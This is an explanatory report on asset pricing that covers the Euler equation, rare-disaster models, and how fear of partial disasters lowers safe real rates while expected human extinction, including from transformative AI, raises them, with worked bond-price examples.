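# Expected human extinction and rare-disaster risk as opposite influences on real interest rates

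## How expectations about the future set the real interest rate

The real interest rate is the return on lending after subtracting inflation. Central banks and government borrowing affect it, but over long horizons standard theory ties it to how much richer savers expect to become and how confident they are that they will live to enjoy it. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on whether savers expect to survive. If they come to fear an event that would halve everyone's income, they want safe bonds more, because a bond that still pays would be worth most to them after such an event. Their demand pushes bond prices up and the interest rate down. If they come to fear an event that nobody would survive, they have less reason to hold bonds, so bond prices fall and the rate rises.

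Much of the recent interest in this subject comes from work on AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that savers who expected either an AI-driven growth boom or human extinction would drive up long-term real rates, and that economists could therefore use those rates to forecast when such AI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied bond yields around the release of new AI models. They distinguish extinction from the rare disasters of the older finance literature, in which an asset keeps paying while consumption is low. The case of an ordinary bond in a future without catastrophe helps explain why that distinction matters so much for bonds.

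### Yields, prices and forward rates

Most bonds promise a fixed number of dollars, so what the holder really earns depends on inflation. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are US government bonds that remove most of this problem. According to TreasuryDirect, the US Treasury's website, the principal rises and falls with the consumer price index, and the interest is a fixed percentage of the adjusted principal. At maturity, the Treasury pays the original or the adjusted principal, whichever is greater. A bond's yield is the yearly return that its price implies if it pays what it promises, and for TIPS this is a real yield.

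On 19 November 2026 the Treasury auctioned ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at a ten-year auction since July 2002, as the German finance site aktiencheck.de reported in *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Ordinary ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.05% at the time. The gap of 2.15 percentage points is roughly the average inflation rate at which the two bonds would earn the same return.

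The theory is easiest with a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment on a fixed date. If it pays 100 in h years and its yield is y, its price is

price = 100 / (1 + y)^h

The same site's *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives real yields for 23 November 2026 of 2.58% at five years, 2.78% at ten and 3.19% at thirty. TIPS pay interest twice a year, so treating these as zero-coupon yields is an approximation, but it is good enough for an example. A claim to $100 of today's purchasing power, payable in ten years, then costs 100 / 1.0278^10, or about $76.02 (own arithmetic, as are the other prices calculated from these yields). If the yield were one percentage point higher, at 3.78%, the same claim would cost $69.00, since a higher yield on a fixed future payment means a lower price today.

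Yields at two maturities also imply a forward rate, the interest rate for a period that starts in the future. The five-year claim costs $88.04 and the ten-year claim $76.02. An investor who sells five-year claims and uses the proceeds to buy ten-year claims has in effect agreed today to lend from 2031 to 2036 at (88.04 / 76.02)^(1/5) − 1, or 2.98% a year.

Forward rates are useful here because they leave out the next few years, when monetary policy can dominate. Chow and colleagues stress that the link between growth and real rates is negative in the short run, when a central bank that holds rates too high slows the economy, but positive in the long run, when high growth causes high rates. Short-run movements can be sizeable. Another aktiencheck.de report, *US-Anleihen* (2026), shows the ten-year real yield rising from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November and attributes the rise to investors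 expecting a tighter Federal Reserve.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, treat the five-year real rate starting five years ahead as a simple first approximation to the economy's steady-state real rate. They warn that it also contains a term premium (compensation for uncertainty about future rates) and a liquidity premium (compensation for holding a bond that is harder to sell), both of which vary over time, but Chow and colleagues judge these distortions plausibly not too large for long-horizon work. Estimates of the US steady-state real rate have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain most of that rise with fiscal, AI or monetary policy news. This is a bigger problem than the premiums for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from the level of rates.

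### The saver's condition

Marginal utility is the value a person gets from one more unit of consumption. It is higher when consumption is low, so an extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $20,000 a year than to someone living on $200,000. Economists write it as u′(C), where C is consumption.

A saver consumes C₀ this year and will consume an uncertain amount C₁ next year. If she lends one unit today at the real rate r, she loses u′(C₀) of satisfaction now and gets back 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁) to her then. Because she does not know C₁, she averages over the possibilities, which is written E. She is also somewhat impatient, so she multiplies next year's satisfaction by e^(−ρ), where ρ is her rate of impatience. With ρ = 1%, satisfaction next year counts for about 0.99 of satisfaction now.

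If the gain is larger than the cost, she should lend more, and if it is smaller she should lend less. She is content only where the two are equal:

u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) (1 + r) E[u′(C₁)]

Economists call this the Euler equation. One person takes the interest rate as given and adjusts her consumption to it, but in a whole economy the interest rate can adjust instead. Chow and colleagues base their argument on the simplest version, in which the path of consumption is fixed. If everyone wants to save more at once, they cannot, because every loan needs a borrower, so r falls until they no longer want to. A change in expectations can therefore move the interest rate today, before anyone's income has changed.

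A one-year bond that pays one unit costs 1 / (1 + r). Rearranging the saver's condition gives that price directly:

bond price = E[M], where M = e^(−ρ) u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)

M, the stochastic discount factor, is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, divided by that state's probability. Suppose consumption is 100 today and will be either 110 or 94 next year, with equal probability. Suppose also that ρ is 1% and marginal utility is 1/C. Then M is 0.99 × 100/110 = 0.90 in the good year and 0.99 × 100/94 = 1.05 in the bad one. A claim that pays one unit only in the good year costs half of 0.90, or 0.450, and one that pays only in the bad year costs 0.527. A safe bond pays one unit in both, so it costs 0.977, which is a yield of 2.4%. The bad state contributes more to the bond's price, even though the two states are equally likely and the bond pays the same in each.

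For a bond that pays in h years, M is the product of h one-year factors. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a price of this form requires little more than the assumption that no one can make a riskless profit from nothing. Stronger assumptions are needed to say that M reflects the marginal utility of the economy's total consumption, and without them we can't infer beliefs about the future from a bond price.

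### From growth to the interest rate

To get numbers, the theory needs a specific shape for marginal utility. The usual choice is constant relative risk aversion:

u′(C) = C^(−γ)

The number γ determines how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls. If consumption halves, marginal utility doubles when γ = 1, quadruples when γ = 2 and rises sixteenfold when γ = 4. "Constant" means that the same percentage loss raises marginal utility by the same proportion for rich and poor people.

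Now suppose consumption is certain to grow at rate g. Next year's consumption is today's times e^g, so M = e^(−ρ) × e^(−γg), and the bond price is e^(−(ρ + γg)). The interest rate, compounded continuously, is therefore

r = ρ + γg

In the Ramsey rule, ρ is the reward impatient people need for waiting. The term γg is the further reward people need to postpone consumption when they expect to be richer later, because they will then place less value on an extra unit.

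Chow and colleagues apply the rule with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate in advanced economies when they wrote. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy for the better, gives a rate of 31%. A bond that pays $100 in ten years would be worth about $82 today at the first rate and $4.50 at the second (own calculation).

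The direction of that result is much more certain than its size. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ here, between 0.2 and 2. That puts γ between 0.5 and 5, so with 30% growth the rule gives a real interest rate anywhere from 16% to 151%. Part of the problem is that γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that is uneven over time, and there is no deep reason why one number should describe both.

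Earlier studies, many of which had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation, tended to find a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates came before higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. These bonds are recent (the US first issued TIPS in 1997), the long windows overlap, and Chow and colleagues describe this evidence as only correlational. They also find a positive link using survey forecasts covering 89 countries and a test based on bursts of patenting that raised growth expectations. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the link is positive, but little evidence about the effect of 30% growth, which no country in the data comes near.

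### Why risk alone lowers the rate

In the two-state economy above, consumption next year is either 110 or 94, with an average of 102. The bond costs 0.977 and yields 2.4%. If consumption were certain to be 102, the bond would cost 0.971 and yield 3.0%, so risk alone lowers the interest rate by 0.6 percentage points.

Because marginal utility is convex, a fall in consumption of 8 units from 102 raises it by more than a rise of 8 units lowers it, so a wider spread of outcomes raises average marginal utility. Savers respond by trying to save more, which economists call precautionary saving. They cannot all do so at once, so they bid up the price of the safe bond instead.

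If the yearly growth rate follows a normal distribution with mean g and variance σ² (growth in logarithms, to be exact), the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here g is the average growth rate. The example holds average consumption fixed instead, so its deduction is slightly larger, ½γ(γ + 1)σ², which gives the 0.6 points.

In normal times the new term is small. If the standard deviation of growth is 2% a year, an illustrative figure for a fairly stable economy, the deduction is 0.08 percentage points with γ = 2 and only half a point even with γ = 5. But it grows with the square of both γ and σ, so it can be large when growth is very uncertain. Chow and colleagues conclude that news can raise expected growth and still lower the real rate if it makes the future uncertain enough. With γ = 2, a one-point rise in expected growth adds two points to the rate, and the standard deviation would have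 to rise from 2% to a little over 10% to cancel that (own arithmetic).

The risk of a partial disaster, meaning a rare event that destroys a share of consumption but leaves people alive, lowers the safe rate through a more extreme version of the same mechanism. Extinction risk does not work through the curve of marginal utility, because extinction would leave nobody to value a payment.

### What the model assumes

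The formulas treat the economy as one representative saver who consumes the total. This is harmless in complete markets, where people can insure against every risk, because trade equalises everyone's M. Real markets are incomplete. Chow and colleagues cite a benchmark by the economist Iván Werning in which uninsurable income risk lowers the rate at every level of growth but does not change how much the rate rises with growth. In other models, the rate need not rise with growth at all. In the one that Caleb Maresca summarises in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI lifts growth from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets, so those who price safe bonds can end up with less to consume while total consumption grows.

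The model also adds up utility year by year, with each year's utility depending only on that year's consumption. If people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would not change marginal utility or the interest rate. New products could have a similar effect if they kept an extra dollar as valuable to people as it was before they became richer. Chow and colleagues concede both points. They conclude that the rate depends on marginal utility and that growth matters only to the extent that it lowers marginal utility, which seems right.

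Finally, every price above assumes that the bond pays its full real amount in every state of the world, including the bad ones. TreasuryDirect describes TIPS as backed by the full faith and credit of the United States, which is close enough to certainty in an ordinary recession. Full payment is a much stronger assumption in a disaster that halves the government's tax base.

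## Why the risk of a partial disaster lowers the safe rate

Economists added disasters to this model because without them it could not explain the return on shares. In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared the model with US data for 1889 to 1978. Shares had earned an average real return of 6.98% a year and low-risk short-term debt 0.80%. The difference, called the equity premium, was about 6.2 percentage points. With ordinary ups and downs in consumption and a realistic safe rate, the model produced a premium of at most 0.35 points.

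Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept the model and added a small chance of a crash. Consumption collapses in the crash year, then grows at its normal rate from the lower level the year after. If a crash halves output and has a 0.3% chance each year, savers with γ = 5.3 accept a safe rate of 0.89% and demand an equity premium of 6.15 points, both very close to their historical values. If a crash destroys only a quarter of consumption, matching those values requires a crash probability of about 1.4% a year and a γ of about 9.

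Barro and Ursua (2011) recount in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* that Mehra and Prescott were unconvinced and wanted historical evidence that such crashes happen often enough.

### From a disaster to an interest rate

Suppose consumption grows at rate g in an ordinary year. With probability p, a disaster also destroys a share b of it, and the bond pays in full either way. The bond price is still E[M], the average of the stochastic discount factor over the two cases:

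- Without a disaster, M = e^(−(ρ + γg)), as before.
- With a disaster, consumption is 1 − b times what it would have been. Marginal utility is therefore (1 − b)^(−γ) times as high, and M rises by the same factor.

Weighting each case by its probability gives

bond price = e^(−(ρ + γg)) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)^(−γ)]

= e^(−(ρ + γg)) × [1 + p((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]

The continuously compounded interest rate is minus the logarithm of this price. The logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small, so

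r = ρ + γg − p((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

This becomes exact as the length of a period shrinks from a year towards zero. If disasters vary in size, the last term uses the average of (1 − b)^(−γ) and becomes −p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1). The deduction for ordinary fluctuations, ½γ²σ², still applies.

The table shows how much each percentage point of yearly disaster probability takes off the safe rate (own arithmetic).

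| Loss b | γ | Marginal utility, relative to a year without disaster | Fall in the safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 2.04 times | 1.04 points |
| 30% | 4 | 4.16 times | 3.16 points |
| 50% | 2 | 4 times | 3 points |
| 50% | 4 | 16 times | 15 points |

Part of each fall in the safe rate comes from lower average growth. A 1% chance of losing half of consumption lowers average growth by half a percentage point, which lowers the rate by 2 points under the Ramsey rule with γ = 4. The other 13 points of the fall come from risk. In that example, about 14% of the bond's price comes from its payoff in the disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening. With a 30% loss and γ = 2, the total fall is much smaller, and lower growth accounts for more than half of it.

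### Measuring disasters

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) looked for the evidence that Mehra and Prescott had asked for. He used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for GDP per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century, 20 of them rich and 15 in Latin America and Asia. He counted any fall of 15% or more over consecutive years as one disaster, however long it lasted. He left out five falls that followed the world wars, because governments were cutting military spending and consumer spending was not falling, except possibly in Canada.

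That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, or a probability of 1.7% a year. The losses ran from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. The US appears once, with a 31% fall between 1929 and 1933, while Germany and Greece each lost 64% around the Second World War.

The average loss understates the effect on interest rates, because marginal utility rises more and more steeply as losses grow. With γ = 4, the average loss of 29% multiplies marginal utility by 3.9, but the average multiple across Barro's 60 disasters is 7.7. At p = 1.7%, a bond that never defaults would therefore yield 11.4 percentage points less than in a world without disasters. With γ = 2, the same disasters lower the rate by only 2.3 points. Five Second World War disasters, in Germany, Greece, Austria, South Korea and the Philippines, account for more than half of the 11.4 points. If destruction on that scale is now much less likely,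 the effect would be much smaller. (All calculations in this paragraph are this report's own, from Barro's list.)

The disasters were also far from independent. By a count of the same list, 47 of the 60 belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. For estimating the chance of a worldwide disaster, the list is closer to three observations than to sixty. Barro notes that three global shocks in a century would make the probability 3% a year.

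Barro and Ursua later improved on Maddison's data, which filled some wartime gaps by interpolation and measured GDP, whereas the theory is about consumption. The two can differ greatly in wars, when governments take a bigger share of output. British consumption fell by 17% in each world war, while British GDP had no disaster in either. With a lower threshold of 10%, Barro and Ursua found 125 consumption disasters in 28 countries, with an average loss of 22%, and 183 GDP disasters in 40 countries, with an average loss of 21%. They added Russia, where consumption fell by 71% during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war. With γ = 4, a loss of that size multiplies marginal utility by about 141 (own arithmetic), so adding or removing a single country can change the estimated safe rate.

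### Why the same disasters make shares pay more

In the simplest version of the model, a share is a claim on consumption, so a disaster that destroys 30% of consumption also destroys 30% of the share's payment. Let s be the share's return in a year without disaster. Savers are content to hold the share only if one unit invested in it is worth one unit today:

1 = e^(s − ρ − γg) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)(1 − b)^(−γ)]

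The extra factor 1 − b is the only difference from the bond. Solving for s in the same way gives

s = ρ + γg − p((1 − b)^(1−γ) − 1)

The share's expected return is lower than s by pb, since with probability p it loses b. Subtracting the safe rate leaves

equity premium = p·E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]

A 1% annual chance of a 50% loss gives the share an expected loss of half a point a year. With γ = 4, savers care 16 times as much about a loss in a disaster as about the same loss in a normal year, so they want 8 points in compensation. Half a point of that covers the expected loss, and the other 7.5 points are the premium. With γ = 2, the premium is 1.5 points. If the loss is 30% instead, the premium is 0.31 points with γ = 2 and 0.95 points with γ = 4 (own arithmetic).

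A rise in p therefore lowers the safe rate and widens the gap between the returns on bonds and shares. This resembles a flight to safety, in which investors move from risky assets to those they expect to pay in bad times. In a 2017 passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Carmen and Vincent Reinhart explained low US yields this way, arguing that investors who feared a war with North Korea were buying Treasuries as insurance.

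The economist Brad DeLong, who wrote the post, objected that Barro's model does not really contain this flight. He is right about share prices. Barro calculates that an increase in p from zero to 1.7% raises the price-earnings ratio of shares from 9.7 to 19.6, because frightened households want to hold more assets of every kind. DeLong pointed out that this would mean share prices were high in 2000 because people feared disaster, and low in 2009 because they did not.

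This happens because γ governs attitudes to both risk and timing. Many later models use a separate number for each. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025) explain in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* that fear of disaster lowers share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (people's willingness to move consumption between years) is above one. The safe rate still falls, but by less. With risk aversion of 5 and a 30% loss, their formula gives a fall of about 5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in p when the elasticity is 1/5, as the single-number model requires, but only 1.4 points when it is 2 (own arithmetic). The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than Barro's numbers for its size.

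### Whether the bond pays

Flight to safety makes sense only if the bond pays in the disaster. Rietz assumes that the safe asset pays in full even in an example where a crash destroys nearly all output, but it is hard to see who would pay.

Barro compared returns during the disasters for which he could find data. In the Great Depression, short-term government bills had an average real return of 7.5% a year, while shares lost 15.3%. Bills also did well in the depressions after 1945. But in the countries he could measure for the First World War, they lost an average of 9% a year in real terms, and in the Second they lost 18% a year, when shares lost 13.5%. Governments seldom repudiated their debts outright. Inflation usually caused the losses, as in Italy, where bills lost more than half of their real value each year between 1943 and 1945.

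To allow for this, Barro assumes that bills partially default in 40% of disasters, roughly the share of the 60 disasters he studies in which a country was directly involved in a major war. When bills default, their value falls by the same percentage as the economy's consumption. In this report's notation, recovery R is 1 − b in disasters with a default and 1 in all others.

Default reduces the bond's insurance value but need not remove it. If consumption halves and γ = 4, a bond that pays in full in the disaster adds 16 times as much to today's price, per unit of probability, as it would without the disaster. A bond that pays half still adds 8 times as much. The risk of disaster lowers the bond's price only if the bond would pay less than one-sixteenth of what it owes.

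With risk aversion (γ) of 4, impatience of 3% and growth of 2.5%, Barro's model gives a safe rate of 12.7% without disasters. Adding disasters lowers the expected return on bills to 3.5%. If the bills never defaulted, they would yield about 1.3% (own calculation). The model's equity premium is 3.6 points, or 5.4 if companies have half as much debt as equity. Since 1954, bills in the seven largest rich economies have returned 1.7% a year, and shares about 7 points more.

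This is a large improvement, but it depends on the choice of γ. Most of the original 12.7% comes from combining γ = 4 with steady growth, so adding disasters partly corrects a problem that high risk aversion created. With γ = 3, the bill rate is 6.1% and the premium on shares in indebted companies is only 2.4 points.

The timing of default also matters. A bond that occasionally defaults in good years still insures its holder against disasters, which it can't do if the disaster causes the default. In an earlier version, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, Barro (2005) assumed that default was no more likely in a disaster than at any other time, though he acknowledged that this describes wars poorly.

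DeLong went further, arguing that fear of war cannot rationally support high prices for ordinary government debt, since wars bring inflation. This seems too strong, because in Barro's calculations fear of disaster can raise a bond's price even if the bond would lose as much as the economy does. But that result requires the bond to lose no more than the economy, and Italian bills lost more. Inflation-linked bonds such as TIPS protect against inflation as long as the government honours the link.

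### A model without any safe bonds

DeLong's other objection is that the model contains no safe bonds. In Rietz's and Barro's models, a safe bond is a loan between identical people, so no one ends up holding any, which economists call zero net supply. In reality, governments have issued an enormous amount of debt, and the question in Equitable Growth's post is why so many safe assets sell for such high prices.

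In *r Minus g*, Barro (2020) accepts that safe assets are in zero net supply in the basic model and replies by adding government debt. As long as the government cannot repay old debt with new debt forever, more bonds today mean more taxes later. Households gain a safe asset and an equally certain tax bill, so their net position does not change.

I think this answers the objection on the direction of the effect. Issuing more bonds does not create more food or housing in a disaster, so a payment then is worth just as much as it would be without the extra bonds. The reply is weaker on the size of the effect because it assumes that households fully account for future taxes and that bondholders also pay those taxes. If savers and taxpayers are different people, the amount of debt can change the price of safe bonds.

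The same paper also lets consumption adjust. People can save by building more capital, on which technology fixes the return. A disaster destroys a share b of the capital, so disasters lower its expected return by p·E[b]. The safe rate must be lower again by the equity premium derived above. Adding the two, the total fall is

p·E[b(1 − b)^(−γ)]

For a 1% chance of a 50% loss with γ = 4, the safe rate falls by 8 percentage points instead of 15 (own arithmetic). With γ = 3.5 and the historical range of disasters, Barro finds that a permanent one-point rise in the disaster probability p lowers the safe rate by 1.7 points.

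### Real rates in American wars

If fear of disaster lowers the safe rate, real rates should fall when a major war breaks out. In most macroeconomic models, they rise instead, because governments borrow heavily to fight. Barro found that expected real rates on short-term US debt fell from 6.3% in 1860 to −6.6% in 1864, from 2.6% in 1914 to −5.7% in 1918, and from 0.6% in 1939 to −6.8% in 1942. The Vietnam War is the main exception to this pattern. He attributes the wartime declines to savers who thought further disasters had become more likely.

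These figures are uncertain. Nominal interest rates barely changed in most of the wars, so nearly all of the fall in real rates comes from higher expected inflation, which nobody recorded at the time. For the years before 1947, Barro estimated it from the previous year's inflation. The same method gives real rates of 5% to 7% for 1931 to 1933, when fear of disaster should have pushed them down. Barro rejects those figures on the reasonable ground that savers did not foresee the deflation, but they may not have foreseen wartime inflation either.

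Government policy is a further problem, especially during the Second World War. Price controls kept official inflation below its true level, so Barro argues that true real rates were even lower than his figures. But controls came with rationing, and a family that cannot buy what it wants will save regardless of what it believes about the future. The Federal Reserve was also holding down Treasury yields, and kept the bill rate at about three-eighths of one percent from 1942, so these yields are very weak evidence of what savers feared.

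Barro considered conscription, rationing and patriotic saving as explanations for low wartime rates, but thought the low rates were too widespread to be due to such special factors. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the Civil War, when the Federal Reserve did not exist, and the First World War, when it had no such policy. However, his earlier research found high interest rates during British wars between 1701 and 1918, although these were nominal rates on long-term debt.

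TIPS avoid the guesswork about expected inflation, but they are too recent to cover any war before Afghanistan and Iraq. The ten-year real yield averaged 3.8% before September 2001 and 2.2% from October 2001 to August 2005. Much of the early decline came before the 11 September attacks. The yield had fallen from 4.2% in May 2000 to 3.3% in August 2001, perhaps because the internet boom had ended, and was 3.0% in October. The wartime evidence is consistent with the theory, but I put little weight on it. Mehra and Prescott also objected that real rates had not moved with the danger of nuclear war. Barro replied that such a war would also make default much more likely.

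### Disaster risk that changes

Barro's main calculations hold p constant. The ratio of share prices to earnings is then constant too, and shares should be about as volatile as the economy. In the model, yearly share returns have a standard deviation of roughly 5%, but over long periods the figure in the largest rich countries has been about 23%. Barro suggested that changes in p could explain the gap. He estimated that a standard deviation in p of about a third of a percentage point a year would move share prices enough, and would make the bill rate vary by 1.8 points a year, in line with the data. Xavier Gabaix (2012) and Jessica Wachter (2013) later built models in which disaster risk varies over time.

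If p is constant, disaster risk lowers short and long yields equally, but a temporary scare lowers short rates more. Suppose p jumps from 1% to 2%, and half of the remaining increase disappears every three years. With a 30% loss and γ = 4, the current short rate falls by 3.2 percentage points, but the forward rate five years ahead falls by only 1.0 (own arithmetic, treating the path of p as known). Long-dated forward rates are therefore poor indicators of a temporary scare, but more useful for detecting a lasting change in beliefs.

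Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2013) modelled disasters that unfold over several years and are followed by a partial recovery in consumption, instead of assuming that disasters are instant and permanent. Barro and Ursúa explain that such recoveries reduce the effect of disasters on the equity premium by making them less permanent. Recoveries also matter for long-term bonds. If consumption halves and γ = 4, a payment made at the low point is worth 16 times its normal value. If consumption has recovered to 25% below its old path when the bond pays, the payment is worth only 3.2 times its normal value (own arithmetic).

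Slowness alone seems to matter less. Barro tried a version in which each crisis lasts five years, and enlarged the losses to include the growth that countries missed while their economies shrank. The expected bill rate was 2.0%, compared with 3.5% in his main version. Enlarging the losses without lengthening the crises would have lowered it to −2.0%.

### Falling rates and trust in governments

Interest rates fell for about four decades after 1980, and some economists have asked whether growing fear of disaster was responsible. If rates had fallen only because people wanted to save more, share prices should have risen sharply along with bond prices, but they rose only modestly. Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio (2018) concluded that disaster risk must have increased substantially, which would keep safe rates low while making investors warier of shares.

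Miller and colleagues reproduce this result in a simpler model. The one-year US Treasury yield minus expected inflation averaged 2.87% in 1984–2000 and −0.53% in 2001–2021. In their model, matching both this fall and share prices requires the yearly probability of a disaster that destroys 15% of consumption to rise from 2.1% to 4.8%.

They doubt that it did. Greater fear should have raised the price of insurance against large falls in the stock market. But the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, averaged about 21 before 2001 and about 20 afterwards. The explanation also requires an elasticity of intertemporal substitution above one, which is hard to verify.

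Their alternative is that investors came to expect better treatment from governments in a disaster. If a bond loses a share 1 − R of its value, its holders demand an extra yield of about

p(1 − R)((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

Miller and colleagues hold p at 2.1%, set γ = 5, and assume that a disaster destroys 30% of consumption. They can then match the data if investors before 2001 expected bonds to lose 16.5% of their value in a disaster, and investors after 2001 expected them to gain 6%. Ordinary bonds gain real value when prices fall in a slump, and the 2008 financial crisis was deflationary. The extra yield falls from 1.7 points to −0.6, which accounts for about two-thirds of the decline in the measured rate.

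British bonds provide some independent support. In the 1980s and 1990s, ordinary British government bonds earned over 1.5 percentage points a year more, after inflation, than inflation-linked ones. The gap then disappeared, as it should have if investors had stopped fearing that a disaster would bring inflation. The earlier gap could also have arisen because inflation turned out lower than investors had expected. Still, this evidence is more direct than the evidence for Farhi and Gourio's explanation, and the stability of the VIX is a real problem for their explanation.

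Growing fear of disaster and growing trust in the government can lower bond yields by the same amount, so a fall in yields does not by itself show which belief changed. Inflation-linked Treasuries (TIPS) do not fully resolve this ambiguity. After 2021, yields rose on both TIPS and ordinary Treasuries, so fear of inflation cannot explain the whole rise. Miller and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to consider losses on all government debt, including TIPS, though they say it is too early to tell whether the change will last. Expectations of higher Federal Reserve interest rates would also have raised both yields.

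## Why the risk of extinction raises the rate

A bond is valuable in a partial disaster because the survivors badly need what it pays. After extinction nobody consumes anything, so a saver has no reason to give up anything today for a payment that would arrive then. The price she will pay for a bond therefore depends on the chance that someone will be alive to receive the payment. When that chance falls, the bond's price falls and its yield rises.

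Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and later turned it into a paper. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes the same mechanism from the lender's side: people who would rather spend their money now will lend it only at a higher rate.

### From survival to the interest rate

The mathematics comes from work on individual death. In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari studied how a person should spread her consumption over a life of unknown length. If she does not care about heirs, she should weight the satisfaction of each future year by the probability that she will be alive to enjoy it.

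Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive that weight in *The Paradox of Doom* for a world with both individual death and human extinction. Suppose extinction is the only danger, with a probability of δ each year. The weight on consumption in year ten is then the probability that humanity survives at least that long, (1 − δ)^10. With δ = 1%, consumption in ten years gets a weight of 90% and consumption in thirty years gets 74%.

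The saver's condition becomes

u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) (1 + r) [(1 − δ) E[u′(C₁)] + δ × 0]

where E now averages only over futures with survivors. If consumption grows at rate g in those futures, a one-year bond costs

bond price = e^(−(ρ + γg)) × (1 − δ)

For small δ, minus the logarithm of 1 − δ is close to δ, so the interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

The formula for a partial disaster gives the same result. The risk of a partial disaster lowers the rate by p((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1), where (1 − b)^(−γ) is the factor by which the disaster multiplies marginal utility. For extinction that factor is zero, so the deduction becomes −p and the rate rises by p.

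Each percentage point of extinction risk, δ, adds one point to the rate, whatever the value of γ. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 1%, the rate is 2% without extinction risk and 3% with δ = 1%. Today's price of $100 to be paid in ten years therefore falls from about $82 to $74 (own arithmetic).

The effect on a bond's yield depends on when savers expect the danger. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put a 10% chance on human-level AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Suppose savers assign a 10% chance to extinction alone. If they spread that risk evenly over thirty years, it adds only 0.35 percentage points to every yield up to thirty years. If they expect all of it between five and ten years from now, the five-year yield does not change, the ten-year yield rises by 1.05 points, and the forward rate for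 those five years rises by 2.1 points (own arithmetic). Rates rise a lot only if savers think extinction is both fairly likely and fairly near.

This makes it hard to infer δ from the level of rates. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that the thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and concluded that markets did not expect a high probability of transformative AI, aligned or not, within 30 to 50 years. But if impatience and growth together account for one point of that rate, the remaining 0.6 points would allow a 16% chance of extinction within thirty years, while if they account for two points, there is no room for extinction risk (own arithmetic). Estimates of impatience differ by much more than one point. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while macroeconomic models typically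 use about 5%. The true figure may already include some fear of death.

### A stochastic discount factor of zero

Finance theory normally assumes that the stochastic discount factor M is positive in every state. If M were zero in some state, an investor could get a chance of a payment for free by acquiring a claim that pays only in that state. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this assumption can fail when people fear extinction. Unless people value payouts that nobody is alive to receive, a claim that pays only after extinction is worthless, so an investor gains nothing by getting it for free. Andrews and Farboodi therefore require only that M is never negative.

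M would also be zero if AI made goods so plentiful that everyone could consume without limit, because an extra unit would then have no value. Andrews and Farboodi cover both cases with a random date T, after which assets no longer matter to anyone. A bond's price depends on the chance that it pays before T. Life after T does not affect the price, as long as that life does not depend on what people own. A higher yield could therefore reflect a greater perceived chance of either extinction or unlimited plenty.

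A numerical example shows what happens to prices. Take the earlier economy in which consumption next year is equally likely to be 110 or 94, and add a 10% chance of extinction that is the same in both cases:

| Claim | Price without extinction risk | Price with a 10% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if consumption is 110 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Pays 1 if consumption is 94 | 0.527 | 0.474 |
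| Pays 1 in both cases (the safe bond) | 0.977 | 0.879 |

The bond's yield jumps from 2.4% to 13.8%, but every price falls by the same 10%, so the ratio between any two prices stays the same (own arithmetic). Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on beliefs about the futures in which M is above zero. If the ratio changes, those beliefs must have changed, and Andrews and Farboodi apply this test to pairs of Treasury bonds.

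The example assumes that extinction is equally likely in good and bad years, which may be wrong for AI. Andrews and Farboodi make a similar assumption but concede that it is unlikely to hold exactly, since more effective AI would probably bring both faster growth and an earlier T. If extinction can happen only in the good year, the bond yields 12.8% instead of 13.8%, because the payments lost are ones that savers valued less. If it can happen only in the bad year, the yield is 14.8% (own arithmetic). The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the rise in the rate if extinction is more likely in good years.

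### The same increase for every asset

A share is also worthless after extinction, so its condition gains the same factor of 1 − δ. With the risk of a partial disaster included as before, it becomes

1 = e^(s − ρ − γg) × (1 − δ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − b)(1 − b)^(−γ)]

The share's return in a year without any disaster, s, is now higher than in the earlier result by δ. The safe rate also rises by δ, so the gap between them stays the same, and the equity premium is still p·E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]. The same reasoning applies to corporate bonds, houses and farmland.

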